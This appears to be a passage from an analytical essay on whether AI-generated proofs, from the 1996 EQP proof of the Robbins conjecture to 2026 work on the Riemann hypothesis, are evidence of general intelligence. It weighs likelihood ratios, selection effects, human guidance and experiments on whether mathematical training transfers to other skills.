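*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

Robbins's equation is easy to verify in Boolean algebra. "Not (*x* or *y*)" covers the cases where both are false, and "not (*x* or not *y*)" covers the cases where *x* is false and *y* is true. Together they cover every case where *x* is false, so negating the two together gives *x*. The hard part was showing that Robbins's equation, with the other two laws, implies the rest of Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many of his students and colleagues, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, and people tried many times to solve it from 1980 onwards, with and without computers.

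In the early 1980s S. Winker showed by hand that, to complete the proof, it would be enough to find two elements, *C* and *D*, for which *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*). EQP started from the assumption that no such pair existed and derived equations until it reached a contradiction on 10 October 1996. The successful search took about eight days and used about 30 megabytes of memory.

The main difficulty was keeping the search small. To combine two equations, EQP had to find substitutions that made part of one match part of the other, and there can be a huge number of these when the order and grouping of terms don't matter. Hurd, in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives an example with 1,044,569 possible matches, which one of EQP's shortcuts reduced to 139. With this shortcut, EQP could in principle miss a proof. Hurd describes the result as the first checkable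 computer proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove.

People were already drawing conclusions about machine minds from the Argonne proof of the Robbins conjecture. In a mailing-list message quoted by Bradbury (2000), Max More cited the proof against the claim that machines can never be creative. *breakthrough in AI*, an online post from December 1996, stressed that the problem was not a "toy" one, though it was on the fringe of mainstream mathematics. By contrast, Dubuque (1996) reposted his older essay on brute force and intuition in chess and mathematics, and wrote that the proof gave him no reason to add to it.

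EQP produced a novel proof, but it could not read a sentence, play chess or do most mathematics. A novel proof is therefore not a sufficient test of general intelligence.

The meaning of "reasoning" determines which premise fails for EQP. If it means finding a chain of valid steps among a great many possible ones, EQP reasoned, and the fourth premise is false because this ability isn't general. If it means something richer, such as seeing analogies between distant subjects, the fourth premise is more plausible, but the third is false for EQP. A correct proof doesn't by itself show which kind of reasoning produced it. The argument is most persuasive to someone who applies the first meaning to the third premise and the second meaning to the fourth.

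A defender of the criterion can reply that EQP is a poor guide to language models. McCune built it for equations, and the Robbins problem can be stated in three short ones. The Riemann proof draws on several fields and takes about 76,000 lines even in its shortened form, and in practice surely no program like EQP could have found it. The defender could restrict the criterion to proofs on that scale, but they would need a reason to think a narrow machine can't produce one, and people once wrongly thought a narrow machine couldn't master chess. The reply also relies on knowing how EQP works, which nobody could have learned from its proof.

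### What is left of the proof as evidence

A novel proof isn't necessary for general intelligence either, since almost nobody ever produces one. But it can still be evidence, and the *likelihood ratio* measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of the proof if the machine has AGI, divided by the probability of the proof if it doesn't. To use it, one writes the earlier probability of AGI as odds and multiplies:

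odds after the proof = odds before the proof × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, before a machine produced the proof, someone gave it a 10% chance of having AGI, or odds of 1 to 9. They think a machine with AGI would have had a 50% chance of producing the proof, and a machine without it a 1% chance. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the new odds are 50 to 9, and the probability of AGI rises to about 85%. If they instead think a machine without AGI would have had a 30% chance, the ratio is only about 1.7, and the probability rises to about 16%.

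Among 1,000 such machines, 100 would have AGI, and 50 of those would produce the proof. If 9 of the other 900 also produced it, 50 of the 59 machines with a proof would have AGI, but if 270 did, only 50 of 320 would.

These figures are only illustrative. The table keeps the 50% chance given AGI and varies the other two.

| Chance of the proof without AGI | Likelihood ratio | AGI at 1% before | AGI at 10% before | AGI at 50% before |
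|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 50 | 34% | 85% | 98% |
| 10% | 5 | 5% | 36% | 83% |
| 30% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 16% | 63% |
| 50% | 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |

Two people can therefore agree on how impressive a proof is and how likely AGI was beforehand, but still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about what a narrow machine could do.

Failure is weaker evidence than success in these examples. If the machine had tried and failed, the 10% would have fallen only to about 5% or 7%, depending on which of the two chances is used for a machine without AGI.

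The 50% is also questionable because it depends on the definition of AGI. It might be reasonable for a machine that outperforms most professionals, but Chen and colleagues' threshold is low enough to include a machine with an ordinary adult's grasp of mathematics. Someone who expected AGI to be at that level might give it a 1% chance of producing the proof, and give machines without AGI a 5% chance because some of them are specialised provers. For that person, a great proof would lower the probability of AGI from 10% to about 2%.

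### How the machine got there

How strongly a proof supports a claim of general intelligence depends partly on its history, which affects how likely a narrow machine was to produce it, though not whether it is correct. Similarly, a teacher learns more about a pupil from an excellent essay written in an exam hall than from an equally good one written at home, where an older sister could help, because a weak pupil is much less likely to produce such an essay in the exam hall.

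If a language model with no special training in mathematics proved a famous conjecture in response to one short prompt, the proof would be hard to explain without a good deal of general ability. A reasonable estimate of the chance of such a proof without AGI might be 1%. If the developer had first trained the model on mathematics for months, with a proof checker supplying the reward, 30% might be more reasonable. Anyone who knew how EQP worked would have put the probability that it was AGI at practically zero before seeing its proof, and even a large likelihood ratio would barely have raised that probability.

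The leading models are much closer to the second case than the first. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge and Claude could also draw on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years. Few other fields have anything like it. This makes the 1% figure hard to defend for any proof by a current model.

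Marcus also compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, which he calls an amazing use of brute force for a special purpose. "Brute force" describes the proof poorly if it means trying possibilities without much idea of which are promising. With ten options at each of only 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, too many to search blindly. Even EQP needed McCune's rules for ignoring most possibilities, and Claude had to learn for itself what was worth trying. So the third premise is fairly safe for Claude, at least in the weaker sense of "reasoning". Calling the proof "special purpose" is a more serious objection, because it denies the fourth premise.

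Sometimes the public doesn't know how a result was produced. In July 2026 Alpöge announced an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one set of polynomials can undo the effect of another. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* noted at the time that outsiders didn't know exactly how he had prompted the model. The counterexample is simple, and the hard part seems to have been finding it among an enormous number of candidates. The result is good evidence of mathematical judgement if the model worked out for itself where to look, but a much less capable system might have been enough if Alpöge told it. A reader who doesn't know which happened should allow for both possibilities, and so draw a weaker conclusion than if the model were known to have worked it out alone.

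### Selection from many attempts

Companies choose which problems to try and which results to announce, so a single success may be very weak evidence of AGI. Suppose that a machine without AGI has one chance in a thousand of solving any particular famous problem, and a machine with AGI has one chance in two. If people pick one problem beforehand and the machine solves it, the likelihood ratio in favor of AGI is 500. Now suppose the machine tries 4,000 problems and the public hears only that it solved a famous one. If the attempts are independent, the weaker machine had about a 98% chance of at least one success, and the stronger machine was practically certain of one. The ratio is then about 1.02, which is almost no evidence.

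Publishing the failures mostly solves this problem. OpenAI disclosed that its 372 October results came from about 4,000 attempts. A machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt would have produced about four. The full count therefore rules out a weak machine that got lucky, but it doesn't show whether the machine is generally intelligent or excellent only at mathematics.

Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work before it found its August result on the zeros of the zeta function. It rejected those ideas itself, and human mathematicians discard most of their ideas too, so the failures are not a reason to discount the success. The result would be weaker evidence if a person had read 650 attempts and recognised the one good idea, because the machine would then have relied on someone else's judgement. Using a proof checker is somewhere in between, because it can reject bad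 proofs without any human insight but can't identify which failed attempts are promising.

McCune's experience with EQP shows that a proof found after many attempts is not necessarily due to luck. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes a report in which McCune says he made many runs, adjusting the search settings in between, and that several of the searches succeeded. Selection had a stronger effect on which results became widely known. Researchers had been trying automated provers on open questions for years, and most people outside the field heard only about Robbins. The New York Times told its readers that the conjectures computers had proved before were easy. Argonne National Laboratory replied in *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* that many of those proofs had been quite difficult.

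### A problem named in advance

People can also choose the target after the fact. In August, Claude was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and instead found a theorem that Anthropic described as an "unintended byproduct". Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that mathematicians were no closer to resolving the hypothesis than they had been a week earlier. The theorem is impressive, but Claude could have found any of several partial results, and Anthropic would presumably have been happy to announce a different one. The relevant probability is therefore the chance of finding *something* worth announcing, which is higher than the chance of finding that theorem.

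The November proof doesn't have this weakness. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that after earlier results it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was different because, over three decades, people had named it more often than any other problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Marks had named it too, along with the twin prime and Collatz conjectures. Naming three problems instead of one weakens the evidence very little, since a machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each would have about a three-in-a-thousand chance of solving at least one.

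But naming a problem in advance doesn't limit the number of attempts. Anthropic's model had already failed in August, and other companies may have tried without telling anyone. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have nearly a one-in-ten chance of producing at least one. That is still far below the near-certainty of a success somewhere among 4,000 problems, so naming the problem in advance makes a proof considerably stronger evidence.

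The proof was also a great surprise. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. When someone asked Claude about the chance that a particular effort would produce a proof within a 40-day window, it estimated 0.05%.

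Surprise alone isn't evidence of AGI, because a result can be equally improbable whether or not the machine has it. But being surprised does limit which probabilities a person can consistently have held beforehand. Anyone who gave AGI a 10% chance, and gave AGI a 50% chance of proving the hypothesis by November, should have given a proof at least a 5% chance (10% of 50%). Someone who would have given it 1% must have started with a lower value for at least one of these figures. If they had put the chance of AGI at 1%, the table shows that a likelihood ratio of 50 raises it to 34%, not the 85% they would reach from 10%.

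### Whether the machine did it

Marcus's main objection is to the second premise. He stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work throughout, and he doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He adds that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. (Marcus says the collaboration took months. The timeline in the announcement covers 41 days, although Alpöge and Claude had worked on other problems before that.)

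Claude's need for guidance from Alpöge counts against AGI under a very demanding definition, a machine that could outperform every mathematician, because such a machine would not have needed the help. It hardly counts against AGI defined as the general intelligence of a well-educated adult, since a machine at that level would have needed far more help than Claude did.

The usual reply to Marcus is that mathematicians also work together. A doctoral student may get the problem, and even the main approach, from a supervisor, and nobody concludes that the student can't think. This shows that guidance doesn't rule out general intelligence, but it does much less to show that a joint proof is evidence for it. We know that students have general intelligence long before they write joint papers, so we don't infer it from the papers. With a machine, the proof is supposed to be the evidence, so it matters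 which parts the machine contributed.

It is more useful to ask what Claude did with what it was given, and how likely a narrow machine would have been to do the same, than to divide the credit by percentage, because if neither Alpöge nor Claude could have finished without the other, all of the result depended on each of them. For example, when Claude suggested how long the chain of theta lifts should be, Alpöge had already found the right setting and the two of them were already examining such chains. Alpöge thought the suggestion remarkable, but he had made some of the hardest strategic choices before it.

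Guidance of this kind probably helps a narrow machine more than a general one, because a narrow machine is more likely to have trouble deciding what to try. Suppose it raises the narrow machine's chance of reaching the proof from 1% to 10%, and the general machine's from 50% to 80%. If the probability of AGI was 10% before the proof, a proof reached with guidance would raise it to about 47%, compared with 85% for one reached without guidance. So Marcus's objection can weaken the evidence a lot even if Claude's part was not small.

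EQP is a difficult case for anyone who puts much weight on attribution. McCune warned that solving the Robbins problem was not just a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button", but his adjustments steered the search without supplying the steps, and he didn't know the solution. Apart from Winker's earlier result, EQP had less mathematical guidance than Claude had from Alpöge, yet it was completely narrow. A narrow machine can therefore work nearly alone, and needing a collaborator doesn't rule out generality. Most of the October results reportedly came from one prompt, and Marcus's objection to the Riemann proof doesn't apply to them. Someone who denies that those results show AGI has to reject the fourth premise instead.

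### Mappouras's rules and the Riemann proof

Mappouras's framework is an attempt to make the first two premises precise. His three rules give different verdicts on the Riemann proof.

*The machine must already contain the information it needs, in a form it can't yet use.* Claude meets this condition, but only in the weak sense that the theorem follows from mathematics it knew. A possible exception is the argument the work started from, which OpenAI published on 6 October, probably too late to be in Claude's training data. If Alpöge gave Claude that argument, or Claude looked it up, the information came from outside.

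*The machine must not already be able to use any of that information.* Claude meets this condition fairly well, since no proof of the hypothesis existed. The failed attempt in August is some evidence that Claude couldn't do the task before, but the November model may have been a different version. Many of the methods in the proof were also already in the literature. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results the proof uses, which would be a sensible place to start separating what was new from what Claude could already apply.

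*Nobody may give the machine further information during the test.* The proof fails this rule because Alpöge's guidance is clearly not allowed. Mappouras makes one exception, for telling the machine whether an attempt passed or failed, so a bare verdict from Lean would be allowed. Lean's error messages give more information, because they show where a proof broke down, but they don't suggest a new idea. Mind Matters puts the rule more bluntly, as a ban on "human intervention".

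One way around the failure is to treat Alpöge and Claude together as the system under test. That system passes, but it includes a mathematician, so it was already known to be intelligent. The other way is to start the test later, after Alpöge had chosen the direction, and count everything he had said by then as information Claude already had. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain could then count as new. But an examiner would need the full record of their conversations to know whether Alpöge had stopped helping by then. The examiner would also be choosing the starting point after seeing the result.

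Mappouras also requires that the ability last, which is harder to check. A proof of tens of thousands of lines is hardly a lucky guess, but it is less clear that the same model could find it again without its notes.

The October results come closer to passing than the Riemann proof does, because nobody seems to have guided the model during most of them. But they are harder to check against the second rule, because some of the problems are so obscure that a forgotten paper could contain most of the answer. So under these rules, a modest result counts for more than a famous one if it is clearer that the machine originated it. That is reasonable in a test of whether a machine can originate something, but it doesn't establish whether a machine that can do so is generally intelligent.

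### Why a hundred more proofs would not settle it

A machine that has proved one famous conjecture is much more likely to prove another, whether or not it has AGI. Two proofs with a likelihood ratio of 50 each therefore do not give a combined ratio of 2,500. Multiplying the ratios would be correct only if the first proof did not make the second more likely.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 machines, 1,000 have AGI. Of the 9,000 without it, 500 are narrow experts in mathematics and 8,500 are weak at mathematics. Each machine with AGI and each narrow expert has a 50% chance of proving a given conjecture, while each weak machine has a 0.1% chance. About 500 machines with AGI would prove it, along with 250 narrow experts and 8 or 9 weak machines. A proof therefore raises the probability that a machine has AGI from 10% to about 66%.

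After a second proof, 250 machines with AGI and 125 narrow experts remain, and practically none of the weak ones. The probability is now about 67%. More proofs will never raise it above two thirds, because the general machines and the narrow experts drop out at the same rate. Nearly all of the increase came from the first proof, which eliminated the weak machines. Only a task at which the general machines do better than the narrow experts can separate the two groups.

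## Whether skill at proof carries over to other work

A novel proof is good evidence of AGI only if machines that are good at proof also tend to be good at other things. Several start-ups that build theorem-proving AI seem to be betting that they do. Their pitch, as Kucharski describes it in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, is that a machine that masters mathematical reasoning will have mastered intelligence.

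Kucharski doubts that skill at proof carries over to other work, because earlier attempts to run human affairs on mathematical lines went badly. The drafters of the Prussian legal code of 1794 wrote more than 17,000 articles, hoping to cover every possible case, but they left technical terms undefined, and judges still met cases the code didn't cover. This suggests that lawyers can't do all their work by deduction from written rules. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a person who is good at mathematics can also become a good lawyer without turning the law into axioms.

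### Why mathematics suits machines

A proof checker can reliably determine whether each of any number of attempts is correct, using very little compute. In many other fields, the nearest substitute is a second model that judges the work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics, points out that a model's judgment is weaker evidence than a proof checker's result.

The difference between a proof checker and a fallible judge matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a judge accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, a proof checker would accept only the 100 correct solutions, while the judge would also accept 495 wrong ones. About five in six of the solutions the judge accepted would be wrong, so a developer who trained the next model on them would be training it mostly on wrong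 solutions.

People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original exercise. *CAM-Bench* (2026) warns that a statement can compile even if its author has replaced the exercise with an easier one. But once people have checked the statement, a developer can use it for millions of attempts at a proof.

Mathematics is also unusual in how much of it is written down. A surgeon relies on skills that no book fully describes, and a chemist has to wait for experiments, but most of what a mathematician needs to prove a theorem is in papers and textbooks. Some of it is also in formal libraries such as Mathlib, which the Lean and Mathlib communities say is the only library that Alpöge's code for the Riemann hypothesis directly builds on.

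### Marcus and the comparison with Deep Blue

Marcus thinks these advantages are a reason not to expect similar success elsewhere. He expects Mathlib to be of little use for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics, and says that formal verification is difficult outside mathematics. In 2024 he predicted that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He also quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. That is true of almost any theorem in pure mathematics, whoever proves it, and it leaves open the question of whether a machine that helped prove such a theorem can also do those jobs.

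The models depend on Lean less than Marcus's account of the Riemann proof might suggest. Fewer than half of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, and human mathematicians checked its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May. *LEAP* (2026) describes a test that separates mathematical reasoning from skill at Lean, using 60 olympiad problems stated in Lean by experts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve such problems in ordinary language, but with 128 attempts at each proof in Lean, it succeeded on only 20% of the basic problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones. Giving it a correct written proof to translate didn't raise either figure. So at least in that model, mathematical reasoning was more than skill at using Lean. The Riemann proof did need Lean, because nobody could have checked 250,000 pages by hand.

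Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is a poor description of the machines. Deep Blue could only play chess. By contrast, OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the model behind the May result as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies. Released models from the same companies converse, write software and do office work. On 6 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67% on the main index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, which covers work in areas such as finance and software. Deep Blue could not have attempted any of it. (Most of the models that produced the famous proofs were unreleased, so these scores are only indirect evidence about them.)

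A model might converse well because it learned from conversations, program well because it learned from software, and prove theorems because it practised on mathematics, with none of these skills helping the others. People would know that such a model could converse from talking to it, and its proofs would add no evidence of that ability. To find out whether practice in mathematics improves other skills, researchers have to train a model on mathematics and test it on other tasks.

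### Experiments on training with mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that did well at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other fields. They then ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, using a set of mathematics problems. They trained one version to imitate worked solutions from a larger model and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

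| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Both versions became much better at mathematics and better at science. But the version trained by imitation became worse at programming and at following instructions, while the version trained by reinforcement learning became much better at programming and very slightly better at following instructions. A high score in mathematics can therefore come with either a gain or a loss in other skills, depending on how the model was trained. The leading companies use reinforcement learning heavily, so the result for that version is probably more relevant to their models.

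Training a model to imitate worked solutions in mathematics can improve its reasoning in other fields. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of training models on mathematics. Short worked solutions often made models worse at other kinds of reasoning. But a model trained on 817 long solutions, which included checking and correcting the work along the way, improved its score by 10.2% on GPQA and 11.8% on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. These are relative gains, so a score of 50% would become about 55%. The model also began to write much longer answers in other fields. The habit of working through a problem at length may be most of what carried over.

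Other experiments compare this kind of transfer with training on the target skill itself. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They trained another copy on 5,000 requests from ordinary conversations, with rewards from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of the same model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and tested each copy on all four. The table gives gains in percentage points.

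| Skill tested | Experiment | Gain from training on mathematics | Gain from training on that skill | First gain as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended conversation | Yin and colleagues | 25.6 | 56.9 | 45% |
| Science | Yang and colleagues | 9.0 | 27.3 | 33% |
| Puzzles | Yang and colleagues | 3.8 | 26.7 | 14% |
| Logic | Yang and colleagues | 9.0 | 76.6 | 12% |

The most surprising result is for logic problems in which the solver has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. A person who had become much better at mathematics would probably find these problems easier. The model that practised on mathematics got 30% of them right, compared with 98% for the one that practised on knights and knaves.

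The science result is harder to interpret. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, but Yang and colleagues' model scored 11% before training on mathematics and 20% after. Yin and colleagues measured the same model at 43% before any training on mathematics. Many of the answers in Yang and colleagues' test were probably not in the form the marking program expected, so some of the nine-point gain may have come from learning to present answers properly. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics didn't change the science score.

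The best evidence for the premise that mathematical reasoning is general comes from programming. Training on mathematics raised the score of Yin and colleagues' model from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, although the training problems included almost no programming. But training on conversations raised the same score to 82.3%, and the score on a standard mathematics test to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% after training on mathematics. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that practice on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles improved performance in mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics did.

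Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from text, and that any of these kinds of practice helped it use what it knew. If that is right, the gain in programming may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from mathematics in particular. Citing the 24-point gain as evidence that mathematical skill turned into programming skill would be misleading without mentioning that practice at conversation did just as well.

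The results on open-ended work mostly favour Marcus. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics gave no improvement over the starting model on three tests of open-ended work, including one of Chinese legal reasoning. Training on other instructions, with answers marked against detailed criteria, raised the average score by 6.3 points. Training on mathematics can also weaken another skill. After Yang and colleagues trained a model on science, further training on mathematics lowered its science score from 38% to 25%.

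These experiments all used fairly small models and problems with known answers, and none of the models could have proved a famous conjecture. AI companies also train their best models on many fields at once, which should prevent some of the losses. The experiments therefore can't show how much Claude's practice at proof helps it with other work. They do show that a model can improve greatly in mathematics and very little in a subject that seems closely related, which considerably weakens the premise that skill at proof carries over.

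### Yudkowsky and "anything you can definitely test"

Yudkowsky took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign that people had long said it would be. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, so the company's uranium isn't immediately deadly, but the company might be able to use the same process to enrich it further.

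Yudkowsky and Marcus both expect the methods to work best where there is a reliable test. Marcus thinks most useful work has no such test, while Yudkowsky thinks there is one for the one kind of work that could lead to success in the rest.

Yudkowsky's prediction also doesn't depend on skill at proof carrying over to other work. A company could apply the same method separately to mathematics, chip design and AI research, and end up with three systems, each excellent in only one field. The fourth premise of the proof argument would then be false, but Yudkowsky would still have been right to worry, because the system for AI research could help the company build a general one.

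At least some AI research has a definite test. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so a researcher who finds a training method that lowers the loss has made measurable progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this kind of task to measure how well models choose experiments. It includes eight new problems in areas such as selecting training data and predicting which answers people prefer.

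In each attempt, a *Researcher* chooses an experiment, a separate AI *Coder* runs it and reports the result, and the Researcher chooses the next one. The Coder is the same for every Researcher, so differences in programming skill shouldn't matter. The Researcher has up to 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each problem as the standard. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model's *compute multiplier* on that problem would be 2.

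Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed a lot between problems. The leading models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the models have mainly become faster at reaching a given result.

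This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that AI can become very good at testable parts of AI research, but it gives little evidence about whether skill at proof was the cause. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments well, in which case the improvement would be a by-product of more general progress. That would support the premise that these abilities are general, but outsiders can't check their suggestion because the companies don't publish everything they train their models on.

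Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI classifier to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published methods. The classifier put none in the category "Invented", which required at least one component that didn't exist in the literature. None of the human experts' submissions reached that category either, so a lack of invention doesn't distinguish the models from the experts on these problems.

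Whether a result can be "definitely" tested is also a matter of degree. Lean gives the same result for a proof every time, while an experiment with a language model can come out differently when repeated. The best human experts measured this variation at the start and ignored any improvement smaller than it, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Experiments also cost more than checking a proof. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the computing for one full attempt costs $100, so 500 attempts would cost $50,000. A trial of a new drug can take years, so nobody could run 500 of them to train a model.

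### Work without a score

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it could automate AI research. But they object that most evaluations of that possibility use tasks where success is easy to verify, and so may be weak evidence of how well AI would do the rest of a researcher's work.

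All three had helped run the test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which did not use a score. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further money for computing. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

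The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the original authors', then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They also got AI reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

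Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. They used OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. This is the most direct evidence against the premise that reasoning good enough for a new proof is general, since a model with that ability failed at research in another technical field.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Most well-educated adults would fail to write a paper good enough for a top conference, so the rejections count against AGI mainly under definitions that require a machine to outperform professionals. But the agents also ignored a limit on the paper's length, spent less than half of their $3,000, and stopped with hours to spare although they still judged the paper not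 good enough in their own reviews. A conscientious adult with no talent for research could have avoided most of those mistakes.

Judging research plans is another task without a definite test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. They compared the models' choices with the preferences of experienced researchers who had discussed their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 46 pairs. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experiment can't show whose choices would have led to better research, but it fits Kapoor and colleagues' view better than Yudkowsky's.

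There is less evidence that the gap is growing. For four of the TasteVal problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models without telling them how they would be scored. The multiplier fell by roughly half for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, although with only four problems the drops could be due to chance. The newer model's multiplier was about eight times the older model's when they were told the scoring method and about nine times when they were not, so the gap was not widening on these problems. But even without the scoring method, the models had a well-defined problem to solve, which the agents writing conference papers did not. Testing whether the gap is growing for that kind of work would require giving successive models similar open-ended questions, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to do with newer models and more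 papers.

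## Mathematical tests that ask for more than a correct proof

When AI systems began to solve olympiad problems, the number theorist Peter Sarnak remarked that this showed more about the competitions than about the machines. Gamburd recounts that Jacob Tsimerman, Sarnak's former doctoral student, asked him what an AI would have to do before he took it seriously. Anyone unimpressed by a machine's proofs should be able to answer that question. Tsimerman later cautioned that people who wait for a machine better than them at everything will have no warning before it arrives.

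Sarnak replied with a test, and other mathematicians and philosophers have proposed their own criteria. They all think a correct proof is only part of what mathematicians want.

### Proofs that people can share

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something mathematicians can understand and pass on to one another, and that it should give them insight. Their reason is that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians often trust results from fields they don't know well, but in principle each of them could check those results. Many people regard formal proofs as the ideal because a program can check every step. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

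In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) similarly calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, and human understanding its product.

An argument passes this standard only if an expert can grasp it and explain it to another expert, so the mathematical community is the judge. Some work done with AI already passes. For example, Buckmaster explained the main ideas of the Euler blow-up proof to Tao in only half an hour on the phone. In their introduction to De Toffoli and Duede's article, the editors deny that any of the AI proofs has given people insight, which seems too sweeping.

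The Riemann proof did not pass when it came out. Neal McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But people immediately began working on an explanation. Rubinstein has added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof to his longer guide. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which lists the steps still taken on trust. Shortening a proof doesn't always make it intelligible, though. Gamburd cites a thirty-line machine proof by McCune, who wrote EQP, in which a reader can't follow any two lines in succession.

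One objection to De Toffoli and Duede is that mathematicians were already accepting proofs no person could check long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Gamburd answers that people devised and understood the strategy, and left the computer only tedious work. That reply is less convincing for a 2016 result about colouring whole numbers. One program produced the proof, which takes up almost 200 terabytes and which nobody has read, and another program checked it.

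De Toffoli and Duede could say that such theorems are true and well established but have no proof. In that case, part of the dispute is about what "proof" means. In 1978 Haken used "proof" for the complete sequence of logical steps and "demonstration" for the argument that a person reads. In his terms, the Riemann hypothesis has a proof but does not yet have a demonstration.

The rest of the dispute is about what people want from mathematics. Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, thinks many of his colleagues would agree with someone who said they didn't care whether God, AI or Terence Tao proved the Riemann hypothesis, and added, "I just want to know". A correct proof from any source would satisfy that person.

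### Whether the machine understood its proof

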